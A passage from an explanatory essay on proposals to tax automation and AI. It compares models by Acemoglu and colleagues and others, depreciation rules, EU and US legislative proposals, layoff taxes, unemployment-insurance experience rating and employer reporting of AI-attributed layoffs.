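If the tax works as designed, firms leave the tasks above θ* to people and so never pay it. Government revenue rises by 1.4 percent in the model, but the increase comes from existing taxes. A legislature that wants an automation tax to replace lost payroll tax revenue would need a different base.

| Policy | Tax on capital | Tax on labor | Automation tax | Change in employment | Labor's share of income |
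|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US system of the 2010s | 10% | 25.5% | None | – | 56.0% |
| Automation tax alone | 10% | 25.5% | 10.15% | +1.14% | 57.9% |
| Automation tax and lower capital tax | 8.39% | 25.5% | 12.9% | +1.59% | 58.4% |
| Automation tax and lower labor tax | 10% | 24.89% | 13.07% | +1.96% | 58.5% |
| Best rates on capital and labor | 26.65% | 18.22% | None | +4.02% | 56.8% |

The automation tax alone would add little more than a quarter as many jobs as the best rates would, but it would raise labor's share of income by more. Total output, after depreciation, would fall by only 0.1 percent. These figures come from a calibrated model, not from data on firms that paid such a tax. Because the model has only one kind of worker, it can't show which workers would keep their jobs.

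### Why a tax on all capital is a poor substitute

If the United States taxes machines too lightly, raising the tax on all of them looks simpler than ranking tasks, but it would reduce useful investment along with so-so automation. Firms use most machines in tasks they automated long ago. If saws became more expensive, a workshop wouldn't go back to sawing planks by hand. It would buy fewer or worse saws, produce fewer boards, and need fewer people to assemble them. Acemoglu and colleagues assume that tasks complement each other in this way, so more capital in automated tasks raises the demand for people in the others.

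In their model, the fall in the capital tax from 20 to 10 percent raised employment by about 1 percent, even though it also encouraged automation. Reversing the cut and changing nothing else would therefore lose those jobs. When the planner cannot lower the tax on labor, the best policy can even combine an automation tax with a *lower* tax on capital in general. The table shows one such case. Another calculation starts from the tax system of 2000 and compares ways of spending the same revenue:

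| Reform, starting from 2000 | Change in employment | Revenue lost per job |
|---|---|---|
| Capital tax cut to 10% (what Congress did) | +1.01% | $162,851 |
| Capital tax cut to 8.58%, with an 11.42% automation tax | +2.43% | $67,316 |
| Labor tax cut to 21.09% | +3.56% | $45,954 |

Some American evidence suggests that equipment as a whole helps employment. In a study cited by Acemoglu and colleagues, Garrett, Ohrn and Suárez Serrato compared counties that gained more and less from faster deductions for equipment. Employment rose 2 percent more in the counties that gained more, and wages did not change. This is the opposite of the Korean finding that some firms hired more after losing a credit, but the American study measured counties rather than firms and included jobs at companies that make equipment. Tuzel and Zhang found that American firms that bought more equipment in response to the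 deductions hired more skilled workers and fewer unskilled ones, so a rise in total employment can hide losses for the people an automation tax is meant to protect.

A higher capital tax performs much better when the government uses the money to cut taxes on labor. This combination (the last row of the first table) produces more than three times as many jobs as the automation tax, and it doesn't require anyone to classify machines. The case for the threshold tax therefore depends on the government being able to sort the country's capital by task but unable to cut payroll taxes by seven points. Political constraints can create that situation, but the same politics would also influence which tasks are taxed.

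### Taxes for routine workers and for lost customers

Other economists arrive at an automation tax by starting from different problems, and each problem leads to a different tax base. *Should Robots Be Taxed?* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2022) addresses inequality. In its model, robots replace routine workers, such as assembly-line workers, and complement everyone else. The government would like to help routine workers directly, but it can observe only what people earn and cannot set a separate income tax for each occupation. A robot tax achieves some of the redistribution by slowing the fall in routine wages.

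Their tax is temporary because it helps people who trained for routine work and can no longer switch. Once those workers retire, the best tax falls to zero, since younger workers have chosen their occupations knowing about robots. Uwe Thuemmel's *Optimal Taxation of Robots* (2018) similarly divides work into routine and other work, and finds that the best policy may be either a tax or a subsidy, depending on how robots change wage gaps. With US figures it is a tax, but the gains are small and become negligible as robots get cheaper.

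Both models assume that a robot is a machine that replaces routine workers, so a tax on robots necessarily falls on labor-replacing investment and the classification problem does not arise. Legislators turning these results into law would face that problem again, because they would have to choose between Korea's broad equipment list and the narrow engineering definition of a robot.

*The AI Layoff Trap* (Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, 2026) focuses on the customers that firms lose through automation. Workers spend their wages, so a firm that replaces them with AI shrinks the market for every firm that sells to them. The firm keeps all of the savings but loses only a fraction of the sales, and its rivals lose the rest. Each firm therefore automates more than is best for the firms as a group, even if all of them can see what is happening.

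The sales lost when a firm automates one task are:

ℓ = λ(1 − η)*w*

Here *w* is the wage for the task, η is the share of lost income that the worker recovers from a new job or from benefits, and λ is the share of income that workers spend on the industry's products. With *N* equal competitors, each firm already bears ℓ/*N* of the loss from its own decision. The tax charges it for the rest:

τ* = ℓ(1 − 1/*N*)

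Suppose the worker earned $60,000, recovers 30 percent of it, and spends half of any income in the industry. Replacing that worker costs the industry $21,000 in sales. With seven firms, the one that automates loses $3,000 of this itself, so the tax is $18,000. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas use these values as an illustration, along with an AI cost of 30 percent of the wage. By their formulas, firms would then automate 65 percent of tasks without the tax and 35 percent with it.

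This tax falls on every automated task, including those that firms would automate anyway. In the model, this does no damage because each task needs a fixed amount of AI, so firms cannot respond by using less or worse technology. Acemoglu and colleagues object to a general capital tax because real firms can do so. A flat charge per automated task might therefore reduce the investment that their threshold tax is designed to spare, depending on whether the charge rises when a firm adds capital to a task it has already automated.

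*The AI Layoff Trap* also finds that a tax on profits does not change how much firms automate. A firm that keeps 70 percent of its profit makes the same choices as one that keeps all of it, since the choices that maximize total profit also maximize 70 percent of it. To change those choices, a tax has to depend on the decision to automate.

The $18,000 figure depends heavily on the assumption that workers spend half of their income on their own industry's products, which almost nobody does. If laid-off insurance clerks spend 3 percent of their income on insurance, the same formula gives a tax of about $1,080 per worker. The two economists argue that a model with several industries would show a larger problem, because layoffs in one reduce sales in all the others. That is plausible, but such a model must also count spending by people who profit from automation, which the economists' basic model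 sets to zero. They show that this spending reduces the excess automation but usually doesn't eliminate it. If the displaced worker's new job pays better than the old one, η is above one and the formula gives a subsidy instead of a tax.

### What a tax office would need to know

| Proposal | What owes the tax | Needed to charge it | Needed to set the rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu and colleagues | Capital in tasks above the threshold | The task each machine does, and what a person would cost in it | How capital and labor supply respond to taxes |
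| Guerreiro and colleagues; Thuemmel | Robots | Whether a machine is a robot, and its price | How robots change wages in each occupation, and how many workers can switch |
| Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas | Each automated task | The share of each firm's tasks that it has automated | Wages, spending, workers' later income and the number of competitors |

Only the robot tax relies on facts that an invoice might show. For the threshold tax, the tax office would have to know that the workshop's machine replaced $12 of labor rather than $20, and the workshop would have an incentive to report $20. In a comment published with Acemoglu and colleagues' article, Lawrence Katz notes that US tax law can separate buildings, equipment and software by type and lifespan, but these categories don't correspond to tasks. Even within software, some products displace workers and others help them. He suggests linking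 asset types to official data on the tasks in each occupation, but doubts that this would be accurate enough.

Katz also doubts that anyone could recognize so-so automation in advance. Driverless trucks might replace long-haul drivers and save little. They might also lead to new highways and cheaper freight, and create local delivery jobs for goods that nobody could previously ship far. He cites French research in which automation raised employment in industries that faced foreign rivals but not in others, so an official would also need to know about a firm's competitors.

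Eric Zwick, who also commented on the article, expects firms to relabel their purchases. When Congress gave faster deductions to short-lived assets, consultants began advising companies on how to reclassify parts of new buildings as equipment, and these specialists now have a professional society. Relabeling would probably be easier under a tax on automated tasks, because the line between two tasks is much less clear than the line between a building and a machine.

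Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas are more optimistic about measurement. They note that a tax authority can demand payroll records and audit purchases of AI, and that even an imprecise tax would bring most of the gain. But payroll records show how many people a firm employs, not how many tasks it has automated. The two numbers match in the model because every automated task removes one worker. In practice, AI might take over a third of each clerk's tasks while the firm dismisses nobody. A new firm that starts with AI and three employees also has no earlier payroll for comparison.

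Acemoglu conceded in the discussion of the article that the practicality of the tax needed more thought. If it proved unworkable, he said, the government could reduce the excessive subsidy to capital and cut payroll taxes instead. That would still remove a bias from the tax code, if the bias exists.

### Does the tax code favor automation?

Daniel Hemel, a law professor, argues in *Does the Tax Code Favor Robots?* that the answer depends on which tax system is used for comparison. An income tax falls on wages and the returns to saving, while a consumption tax falls only on spending and leaves the normal return to saving untaxed. The United States taxes capital income at a reduced but positive rate, so it favors capital compared with an income tax and penalizes it compared with a consumption tax. In his view, calling the system biased assumes an answer to the old dispute over which of the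 two taxes is better.

He also tests the common claim that immediate deductions make robots artificially cheap. In his example, a worker earns $100,000 over seven years, or about $14,286 a year. At 10 percent interest, those wages are worth $69,549 today, so the comparable robot costs that much. The firm can deduct the robot's price immediately. But under a full consumption tax, it could also put $69,549 into another investment, deduct that immediately, and withdraw money each year to pay the worker. The tax on each withdrawal cancels the deduction for the wage. The firm gets the same deduction today in both cases, so it picks whichever option is cheaper before tax.

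The arithmetic is right, but US law is not a full consumption tax. Firms can deduct interest as well as the price of the machine, so the effective rate on a debt-financed machine could fall below zero. Hemel's example also leaves out the payroll tax. He justifies this by citing the standard view that workers bear that tax through lower pay, so it doesn't make them more expensive to employ. This holds if people work just as much when their take-home pay falls. With the labor supply elasticity of 0.7 that Acemoglu and colleagues use, some people would work less, and employers would have to bear part of the tax to keep them.

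The choice of baseline also looks less arbitrary in their model than in Hemel's essay. They compare US rates with the optimal rates under their formulas, not with an income tax. If the supply of capital responded without limit to its return, the optimal capital tax would be zero, as under Hemel's consumption tax. The disagreement is then partly about how strongly the supply of capital responds, which economists can try to measure. Under the two formulas, the US rates of the 2010s would have been optimal if the elasticity of capital supply were about 2.8. The system was biased against labor if the elasticity was lower than that, and against capital if it was higher.

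Acemoglu and colleagues chose 0.65, based on studies of how wealthy Europeans responded to wealth taxes. Zwick cites estimates of 6 to 14, from a study of how the supply of equipment responded to temporary tax breaks. Robert Hall, another participant in the discussion, considered any figure below one extremely low. Acemoglu replied that capital may move easily between firms while total household saving responds much less. He is probably right that the wealth-tax studies come closer to the quantity in his formula, but they cover small groups in small countries, and foreign investors can also supply capital to the United States. So the direction of the bias is less certain than the precise rates suggest.

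Hemel also argues that much of a robot's price pays the engineers who designed it, and they owe income and payroll taxes too. A bar that replaces its bartenders with robots is partly replacing some taxed workers with others. The model leaves out the engineers because its households turn savings directly into capital. Counting the engineers' taxes would narrow the gap between the two rates, especially for software, where salaries are a large part of the cost.

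Alex Muresianu of the Tax Foundation, a think tank that favors taxing consumption, makes the simpler objection in *When Taxing AI, Don't Reinvent the Wheel* that the tax code does not favor automation. Firms can deduct wages in full as they pay them, but have historically had to spread deductions for equipment over several years, which makes those deductions worth less.

Muresianu's argument is correct about the corporate tax, but it doesn't contradict the estimate of 25.5 percent. That figure already assumes that wages are fully deductible, and it includes only payroll tax, income tax and the discount on benefits. When a firm can deduct a machine as quickly as a wage, the corporate tax treats the two alike, but the payroll tax still applies only to the wage. The argument is stronger for long-lived assets such as buildings, whose deductions can take decades.

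### Depreciation rules since 2020

The 2017 law allowed full expensing through 2022, meaning that firms could deduct the entire cost of most equipment and software at once. The share they could deduct at once then fell to 80 percent in 2023, 60 percent in 2024 and 40 percent at the start of 2025. Later that year, the One Big Beautiful Bill Act restored full expensing without an end date. Muresianu writes that this puts short-lived assets on par with operating costs such as wages but leaves most long-lived assets at a disadvantage. A company that builds an AI data center can generally deduct the cost of its servers at once but must spread the cost of the building over 39 years.

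The effect on the estimates is moderate. With the corporate tax that companies actually paid in 2018 and a typical five-year schedule, the formula for share-financed equipment implies that the drop in expensing from 100 to 40 percent raised the effective rate by about 4 percentage points. The rate on equipment probably rose from 5 percent but stayed below the 10 percent of the 2010s, and has since returned to about 5 percent. The change is not larger because, as Zwick's comment explains, expensing moves deductions forward in time but does not increase them, so its value depends on interest rates. Interest rates have risen since he wrote, which makes expensing worth more today.

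Current law is therefore closer to the 5 percent capital tax rate that Acemoglu and colleagues modeled for 2018 than to the 10 percent rate behind their main results. They calculated the 10.15 percent automation tax for the older system. With capital taxed at 5 percent and labor still at 25.5 percent, the case against the tax code is stronger in their model, since the elasticity of capital supply would have to be about 6, not 2.8, for the current rates to be optimal. The permanent rule also fits their method better than the temporary ones did, because they assume firms expect current tax rules to last.

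## Taxes on the worker a machine replaces

A legislature could avoid classifying machines and tasks by basing the tax on the worker who used to do the job. Payroll and tax records show what that worker earned and how much tax was collected on it. Some proposals would tax the machine as if it earned the same pay, while others would charge the employer for letting the worker go. Either way, someone has to establish that a machine replaced the worker.

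### The European Parliament's smart robots

Mady Delvaux, an MEP from Luxembourg, wrote the first draft of the European Parliament's *Civil Law Rules on Robotics* (2016). The draft mostly concerned who should pay when a robot injures someone or damages property. But Delvaux also worried that robots would take over much human work and leave social security short of money. The draft therefore suggested that companies might have to report how much robotics and AI contributed to their results, so that governments could use the figures for taxes and social security contributions.

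An annex listed three things companies would have to disclose: the number of smart robots they used, the social security contributions they saved by using robotics in place of people, and the amount and share of their revenue that came from robotics and AI. Only the first is a simple count. To report the second, the table workshop from the first section would have to estimate how many cutters it would employ without its machine. If sales had grown by 40 percent, the answer could be the 20 it once had or the 28 it would now need. The third is even harder to report because the workshop sells only finished tables, so the machine's share of the revenue depends on how the accountant divides it.

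The draft defined a smart robot as one that has a physical body, gains autonomy through sensors or by exchanging data with its environment, and adapts its behavior to that environment. The ability to learn was optional. These criteria suit a law about accidents, because a machine that moves around and changes its behavior can hurt people in ways its maker didn't foresee. But they are a poor guide to which machines replace workers. A robot that mows its owner's lawn might count, while software that processes insurance claims would not, however many clerks it replaced, because it has no body.

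The economist Robert Seamans and two colleagues faced a similar problem in deciding how the US Census Bureau should ask manufacturers about robots. According to Brookings' *Tax not the robots*, the survey counted machines that weld, pack, stack goods on pallets or load other machines. It excluded driverless forklifts, automatic storage systems and computer-controlled machine tools, though South Korea's tax credit covered at least the last two. A driverless forklift plainly does a driver's work and would probably have been a smart robot under Delvaux's criteria, but the survey did not count it as a robot. The survey would have counted a welding arm that repeats one program without sensing anything, which would probably not have met Delvaux's criteria.

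Seamans expects trade groups to lobby over which machines are taxed, since a tax on robotic arms but not forklifts would burden manufacturers and exempt warehouses. A definition that included office software would also cover the accounting packages that took over bookkeepers' work long ago. The Brookings article also describes robots that help Japanese nursing home staff lift patients. A study of these homes found that the robots complement workers and reduce turnover. A general robot tax would apply to these robots, even though many prefectures subsidize them.

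The disclosure duty was gone from the text by January 2017. The committee's version, the European Parliament's *Report with recommendations to the Commission on Civil Law Rules on Robotics* (2017), proposed only to examine a tax on the work a robot performs, or a fee for using and maintaining it, to support and retrain people who had lost their jobs. On 16 February 2017 the full Parliament deleted that passage too, along with a call for a debate on basic income. The Italian newspaper il manifesto reported in *European Parliament* that liberal and conservative groups won the vote against a basic income financed by a robot tax by 328 to 286.

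Insurance Journal's *EU Lawmakers Call for Law Regulating Rise of Robots, Including Self-Driving Cars* (2017) describes this as the rejection of a robot tax on owners. That makes the proposal sound more developed than it was, because the deleted passage set no rate and did not define the work a robot performs. The resolution was only a recommendation to the European Commission, which could decline it if it gave reasons. The final text, the European Parliament's *Civil Law Rules on Robotics* (2017), still asks developers to focus on complementing human abilities instead of replacing them, but it no longer asks companies for figures that would show whether their robots complement or replace those abilities.

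### A wage for the machine

The day after the vote, Bill Gates came out in favor of taxing robots. In the interview *Bill Gates* (Delaney, 2017), he gave the example of a factory worker who does $50,000 worth of work a year and pays income and social security tax on the pay. If a robot takes over the work, Gates would tax it "at a similar level". At the American rates described in the previous section, roughly a quarter of pay, the tax would be about $12,500 a year for as long as the robot works. By comparison, South Korea's 2018 cut cost the buyer of a $100,000 machine a one-time $2,000.

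Gates wanted the money to pay for work that people do better, such as caring for the elderly and teaching smaller classes. He was also willing to slow automation while governments learned how to help the places it hit hardest. He did not propose a way to measure the tax due on a robot. Abbott and Bogenschneider (2018), in *Should Robots Pay Taxes?*, quote him saying it was a good time to start discussing "exactly how you'd do it, measure it".

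In *Taxing Robots?* (2017), Xavier Oberson, a tax law professor at the University of Geneva, considers an income tax on an imputed wage, the pay a human would have received for the machine's work. The employer or owner would pay the tax at first, but Oberson thinks the robot might become the taxpayer if the law gave robots legal personality. An article from CDBF, a Swiss center for banking and financial law, adds that governments could also charge social security contributions on the imputed wage. It cites as a precedent Switzerland's long-standing tax on the rental value of owner-occupied homes.

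Unlike an equipment tax, an imputed-wage tax would be the same for both of the workshop's possible cutting machines, because each replaces $12 of labor per table. At a rate of one quarter, the tax would be $3 per table. The $11 machine would then cost $14 per table, more than the cutters, so the workshop would keep its staff. The $2 machine would cost $5, and the workshop would still buy it. The threshold tax that Acemoglu and colleagues propose would also keep the workshop from buying the $11 machine, but it would collect nothing on the $2 one.

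Without the tax, the $2 machine lets the workshop cut its price by 10 percent, and at a demand elasticity of about 2.1 it keeps all 100 workers. With the tax, the price can fall by only 7 percent, so sales grow less and the workshop needs about 93 workers. An imputed wage measures the displacement effect well when the replaced work is easy to identify, but it ignores the productivity effect. The tax therefore falls on a machine that would otherwise have left employment unchanged.

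The most detailed objections come from Yanis Varoufakis, the Greek economist and former finance minister. In *Taxing robots won't work, says Yanis Varoufakis* (2017), he imagines a farmer, Luke, who replaces his harvester driver, Ken, with a robot. The tax office can use Ken's last salary as the reference for the tax. But Ken's pay would have changed had he stayed, and Luke and the tax office would soon be arguing over what raises he would have received.

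The tax office could settle part of that argument with official wage statistics, by linking the reference salary to the average pay of harvester drivers, as long as enough people still drove harvesters. But if robots pushed drivers' pay down, the imputed wage would fall too, and the tax would fall most in the occupations where automation had cut pay the most.

Varoufakis next points out that some robot-operated machines will never have had a human operator, a problem that statistics can't solve. A robot that replaces a driver has a predecessor with a salary, but there is no such predecessor for a machine designed to run without an operator, or for an AI system that reads every email a company receives, which no company ever paid people to do. The Swiss precedent doesn't help here, because a tax office can estimate the rental value of an owner's house from the rent neighbors pay, but nobody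 earns a wage for a task that has been automated everywhere.

The tax office could still estimate what it would cost to have people do the work by hand, but the results would soon become absurd. By Bessen's figures, output per worker in American cotton textiles rose nearly thirtyfold over the nineteenth century. If a loom let one weaver do the work of 30 people, the mill would be taxed on the wages of the other 29. At a rate of one quarter, it would owe more than seven times the weaver's own pay. Conscious Entities, a blog about the philosophy of mind, describes the same problem with a hypothetical firm that replaces ten people with ten robots, pays tax on ten salaries, and then speeds the robots up. The firm objects that it can't owe tax forever on salaries unrelated to its current business.

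Varoufakis also asks why Luke should pay for Nexus and not for the harvester, which displaced far more people. A legislature could exempt every machine in use before the law took effect. That would be workable but would favor established firms over new ones with the same equipment. Varoufakis thinks a one-time tax on robot purchases doesn't solve the problem either, because manufacturers would build the AI into the harvester and nobody could tax the two separately.

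Oberson and the CDBF article offer a simpler alternative, a fixed charge that approximates the value a robot creates. Oberson's *How taxing robots could help bridge future revenue gaps* describes it as a lump sum based on an approximate ability to pay. It would need no reference salary, but it would need a legal definition of a robot, which brings back the problem of the driverless forklift. Varoufakis would instead have companies place a share of new stock in a public trust that pays everyone a dividend. *A Tax on Robots?* (Varoufakis, 2024) repeats that recommendation for AI. This would spread the gains of automation without having to determine who lost a job to it.

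### Charging for the layoff

A tax on layoffs avoids having to value a machine's work each year, because the employer pays when it lays off a particular worker. Abbott, a law professor, and Bogenschneider, a tax scholar, include such a tax among five options for making the tax system neutral between people and machines. Employers would pay an extra federal tax to the extent that the Treasury determined their layoffs were due to automation. The proposal doesn't specify an amount.

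Abbott and Bogenschneider foresee that firms expecting the law to pass would avoid the tax by dismissing people early, so that fewer were left to count when it took effect. They therefore consider a retroactive starting date a practical necessity. After the law is in force, a company that may one day automate a job still has a reason to give it to a contractor or a temporary worker from the start.

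Another of Abbott and Bogenschneider's options is a "corporate self-employment tax", which does not depend on layoffs. It would apply when a company's ratio of profits to total pay was unusually high for its industry, and would aim to recover the wage taxes that the company avoided. The engineer William Meisel had suggested a similar tax based on sales per employee. Abbott and Bogenschneider prefer profits because a sales ratio would penalize discount retailers, which have high sales but low profit margins.

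A profit ratio can misjudge which firms have replaced workers. So-so automation produces small savings and therefore small profits. A firm that replaced half its staff with barely cheaper machines might stay under the limit, while a drug company with one valuable patent might exceed it without having replaced anybody. But the ratio is easy to calculate, and it would cover a company that never had any workers to lay off.

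The remaining three options are broader. Congress could deny highly automated firms part of their depreciation deductions, but the Treasury would have to define "highly automated." Congress could instead eliminate the employer share of payroll taxes, which would remove the advantage of machines but also deprive Social Security of revenue. The third option is to raise the corporate tax rate, which would also tax firms that had automated nothing.

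In September 2019, Bill de Blasio, then mayor of New York City and a candidate for president, proposed that large companies pay five years of payroll taxes up front for each job they eliminated through automation without providing an adequate replacement job. For a worker who earned $50,000 a year, that would be $38,250 if it included both the employer's and the employee's share. A new federal agency would have decided whether companies could go ahead with automation that displaced workers. Applying the tax would have required judging whether automation had eliminated a job and whether the replacement job was adequate.

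State legislators returned to the idea once companies began to link layoffs to AI. The New York State Senate's *New York workforce stabilization act* (2025), bill S1854-A, is the most detailed proposal. It would add a surcharge of 2 percent of a corporation's "business income base" if the corporation dismissed enough workers, or substantially cut their hours, because of algorithms, AI or robotic hardware. The threshold is 25 workers for employers with 100 to 250 people, 50 for those with up to 500, 100 for those with up to 1,000, and 250 for larger employers. The money would go to retraining and workforce programs or to the state's unemployment insurance fund.

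These thresholds treat similar firms very differently. An employer of 1,000 people reaches the threshold when it displaces a tenth of them, while an employer of 1,001 can displace almost a quarter and owe nothing. A company with 100,000 workers reaches the threshold at a quarter of 1 percent. Because the surcharge is a share of income, it also has little to do with the harm. A company with a $100 million base pays nothing if it displaces 249 people, $2 million if it displaces 250, and nothing more for the next thousand. A company without taxable profit apparently pays nothing, however many workers it displaces. The bill doesn't specify the period over which the state would count displaced workers.

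The bill also imposes a second surcharge of another 2 percent on corporations that use AI for data mining, which it defines as pattern-based searches or other analyses of an electronic database. Almost any large company now does this. If the state read the definition literally, most employers would owe the second surcharge whether or not they had dismissed anyone, and the thresholds in the first would determine only whether they owed that one too.

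The New York State Assembly's *Assembly Bill A5429A* (2025) is similar, but the version Assembly member Bronson introduced was simpler, with a surcharge that applied above 15 displaced employees. *AI Workforce Protection Bills Emerge as States Weigh Job Displacement Risks*, from MultiState, a firm that tracks state legislation, describes two more bills. New York's A 3719 would tax employers who displace workers by adopting AI, and Mississippi's HB 1810 would charge employers with more than 50 workers up to $10,000 for each position lost to AI. Neither gained much support. New Jersey legislators instead proposed a credit of up to $750,000 for employers that deploy AI and maintain their headcount.

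Taxing companies for the workers they replace is more popular with voters than with legislatures. *34 Ways to Tax AI* (Ramzanali, 2026) lists a layoff tax and a displaced worker surcharge, and cites a poll in which 69 percent of working-class voters supported taxing "large corporations that replace workers with AI". The poll question was worded as if those corporations could be identified.

| Proposal | Trigger | Amount | What someone must prove |
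|---|---|---|---|
| Gates | A robot does work that a person did | About the tax on that person's pay | Whose work the robot does, and what the pay would be |
| Oberson | Robots or AI do work comparable to people's | Tax on an imputed wage, or a fixed sum | A comparable wage, or that the machine is a robot |
| Abbott and Bogenschneider, layoff tax | Layoffs due to automation | Not specified | That automation caused the layoffs |
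| Abbott and Bogenschneider, self-employment tax | High profits relative to pay | Roughly the wage taxes avoided | Profits, pay and the industry norm |
| De Blasio | A large company automates jobs away without adequate replacements | Five years of payroll taxes per job | The cause, and whether the replacements are adequate |
| New York S1854-A | 25 to 250 workers dismissed or on much shorter hours because of technology | 2% of the business income base | The cause, for enough workers to reach the threshold |
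| Mississippi HB 1810 | A position displaced by AI | Up to $10,000 per position | That AI displaced the position |

### How unemployment insurance charges for layoffs

The United States already taxes job separations. Employers pay for unemployment insurance, and a firm's rate later rises if its former workers claim more benefits, a system called experience rating. David Ratner of the Federal Reserve Board, whom Abbott and Bogenschneider quote, wrote in 2013 that no other member of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, finances its unemployment insurance this way. The original aim was to make high-turnover firms bear the cost and to encourage steadier employment.

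States use different formulas to recover some of the benefits from the employer that laid the workers off. Suppose the workshop lays off its 20 cutters and each draws $6,000 in benefits, or $120,000 in total. The state taxes the first $10,000 of each worker's annual pay, or $800,000 for the 80 who remain. Raising the workshop's rate by 5 percentage points would recover the benefits in three years. If the state's maximum rate allows an increase of only 3 points, the workshop repays $72,000 over those three years and other employers cover the rest. Once a firm has reached the maximum rate, another layoff may not increase its tax bill.

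The charge is better than a fixed sum per layoff because it reflects part of the harm. If a cutter finds a new job within a week, he draws almost no benefits and the workshop pays almost nothing, but it pays much more if he searches for months. The tax in *The AI Layoff Trap* similarly falls as workers recover more of their lost income. However, benefits run out after about half a year in most states, so experience rating doesn't charge the workshop for the wages a cutter loses if he spends the next decade in a job that pays less.

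Experience rating works mainly because the state doesn't have to determine whether technology caused a worker's departure. It needs to know that the worker left and claimed benefits, and whether the worker was laid off, resigned or was dismissed for misconduct. Employers often dispute even that last point, because workers who resign or commit misconduct usually can't collect benefits. The workshop pays the same rate whether it laid off the cutters because it bought a machine, lost its largest customer or moved to another state.

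Abbott and Bogenschneider would use the states' layoff data and have the Treasury determine whether automation caused the layoffs. The states ask employers what happened, but the Treasury would have to decide whether the workshop would have kept its cutters without the machine. Courts make similar judgments in discrimination cases, where they use emails, timing and the treatment of other workers to decide why an employer dismissed someone. For the tax, a contract with an AI supplier that promised to eliminate 60 clerks' jobs would be good evidence. But discrimination cases take months and usually involve a few people, and a tax on thousands of employers would need much quicker answers.

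Congress could raise the charge for all layoffs, regardless of cause. The tax would be as practical as unemployment insurance, but it would no longer be an automation tax, because a builder with seasonal layoffs would pay more than an insurer that gradually replaced its clerks with machines.

### Jobs that disappear without a layoff

Employers can reduce their staff without dismissing anyone. If two in every hundred workers quit each month and the workshop replaces none of them, it shrinks from 100 people to 80 in about eleven months. The remaining cutters can move to assembly, and the machine takes over the cutting. Under New York's S1854-A, the workshop would owe nothing, because it neither terminated anyone's employment nor cut anyone's hours. A legislature might be happy to encourage attrition because it is kinder to workers than a layoff, but it leaves no more cutting jobs for people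 looking for one.

Hires that a machine prevents are harder to count. Suppose the workshop's machine lets it sell 1,250 tables a week, and it still employs 100 people. Without the machine, it would have needed 125 people to make that many tables, which suggests that the machine prevented 25 hires. But at the old price it would have sold only 1,000 tables and needed 100 people, which suggests that the machine prevented none. A tax on layoffs avoids this problem because the workshop laid nobody off. A tax on "displaced positions", such as Mississippi's, would need a rule for choosing between the two counts if the definition went beyond people the firm actually employed.

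Outsourcing can put the layoffs and the AI in different companies. An insurer could close its claims department and send the work to a contractor that processes claims with AI and has dismissed nobody. S1854-A may cover the insurer, since it applies to layoffs due to "any system or process" and doesn't say who must own it. The insurer would reply that it dismissed its clerks because the contractor offered a better price, and that it doesn't know how the contractor does the work. If the contractor first employed people abroad and replaced them with AI a year later, the claim that AI had displaced the insurer's clerks would be very weak.

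New firms that start out automated have no one to lay off. A two-year-old insurer with ten employees and a large AI bill would owe nothing under any of the layoff taxes, even if it took customers from companies with thousands of clerks. Those companies would dismiss people without having automated anything, yet they would face questions about whether automation caused the layoffs. Of the proposals in the table, only the profit ratio would tax the new insurer without requiring an imputed wage or a definition of a robot, and only if the insurer was profitable.

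### What employers report

Most of these taxes would depend on employers' own accounts of why they cut jobs. S1854-A would require employers of more than 100 people to assess each AI system before using it and at least every two years afterward. In each assessment, the employer would estimate how many employees AI had already displaced and how many it was expected to displace, but the bill gives no method for making these estimates. An honest estimate could bring the company to the threshold for a surcharge of 2 percent of its income base.

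Employers now volunteer which layoffs they attribute to AI, when doing so costs them nothing. Goldman Sachs counts 208,000 such layoffs from May 2023 through October 2026, or about 5,000 a month, according to Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (December 2026). American employers lay off or discharge well over a million people in an ordinary month, so even if every layoff in Goldman's count was in the United States, those attributed to AI would be less than half of 1 percent of the total.

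A fair number of companies publicly blamed AI for job cuts, but the count doesn't establish that 208,000 people would still have their jobs without AI. A company with falling sales may prefer to tell investors that it is becoming more efficient, and one that has spent heavily on AI may cut staff to pay for it before the AI can do their work. Both would inflate the count. But the count also misses cuts at companies that don't mention AI, and jobs lost through attrition or reduced hiring. Nobody knows how large either error is, so the true figure could be well above or below the count.

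A count of layoffs attributed to AI leaves out hiring. A company that attributes 1,000 layoffs to AI and hires 1,200 people for new work still adds 1,000 to the count. That is the right number for a tax meant to compensate people who were dismissed, provided the company has named the cause correctly. A tax on labor-replacing investment needs a measure that also includes the growth in sales and the people hired because of it.

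The count is also small as a tax base. Mississippi's maximum of $10,000 on every one of these layoffs would have raised about $2.1 billion over three and a half years, or roughly $600 million a year. If each worker had earned $50,000, de Blasio's charge would have been $38,250 per layoff and raised nearly $8 billion over the same period. Actual revenue would be lower, because a company that owes that much for each layoff it attributes to AI has a strong reason to attribute it to something else.

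Members of Congress have proposed collecting the information without the tax. Fortune (2026) reports that a bill co-introduced by Representative Sara Jacobs would require federal agencies and big companies to tell the Department of Labor when they lay people off because of AI. Another bill, from Representatives Foushee and Casar, would have the Government Accountability Office, which investigates for Congress, study the jobs that AI creates, eliminates or changes. A Senate bill of November 2025, the AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act, would also ask employers how many positions they had decided not to fill, and how many people they had hired or retrained, because of AI. MultiState also describes a New York bill on workforce reporting.

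Questions about unfilled positions and new hires would address two of the largest gaps in Goldman's count. The answers would still be opinions about cause, but employers would have less reason to slant them because no tax would depend on them. Employers might still do so if they expected Congress to use the reports to design a tax. The reports would be most useful for comparing similar companies. If two insurers bought the same claims software and only one reported any displaced clerks, an investigator could look into why their reports differed.

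The U.S. Senate's *National Workforce Transition Fund Act* (2026) relies less on employers' explanations. Along with other measures, such as grants for employers to keep or retrain workers, it would pay to modernize labor market information systems so that policymakers could better measure disruption from AI. Better systems could show that claims clerks' jobs were disappearing faster in one state than in another. Researchers would still have to find out whether AI was the reason, and the tax office could not tell from an occupation's average which insurer should pay.

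## Machine levies based on value added

A tax office can calculate a firm's value added from its accounts, even if it can't tell which machines replaced which workers. Value added is a firm's sales minus what it buys from other firms, and it goes either to workers as wages or to capital as profit, interest, rent and depreciation. If an insurer replaces clerks with software it owns and keeps the savings, its wage bill shrinks but its value added stays the same. Several politicians have therefore proposed taxing firms on value added, or on the part they don't pay as wages, without defining a machine.

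### The German and Austrian proposals

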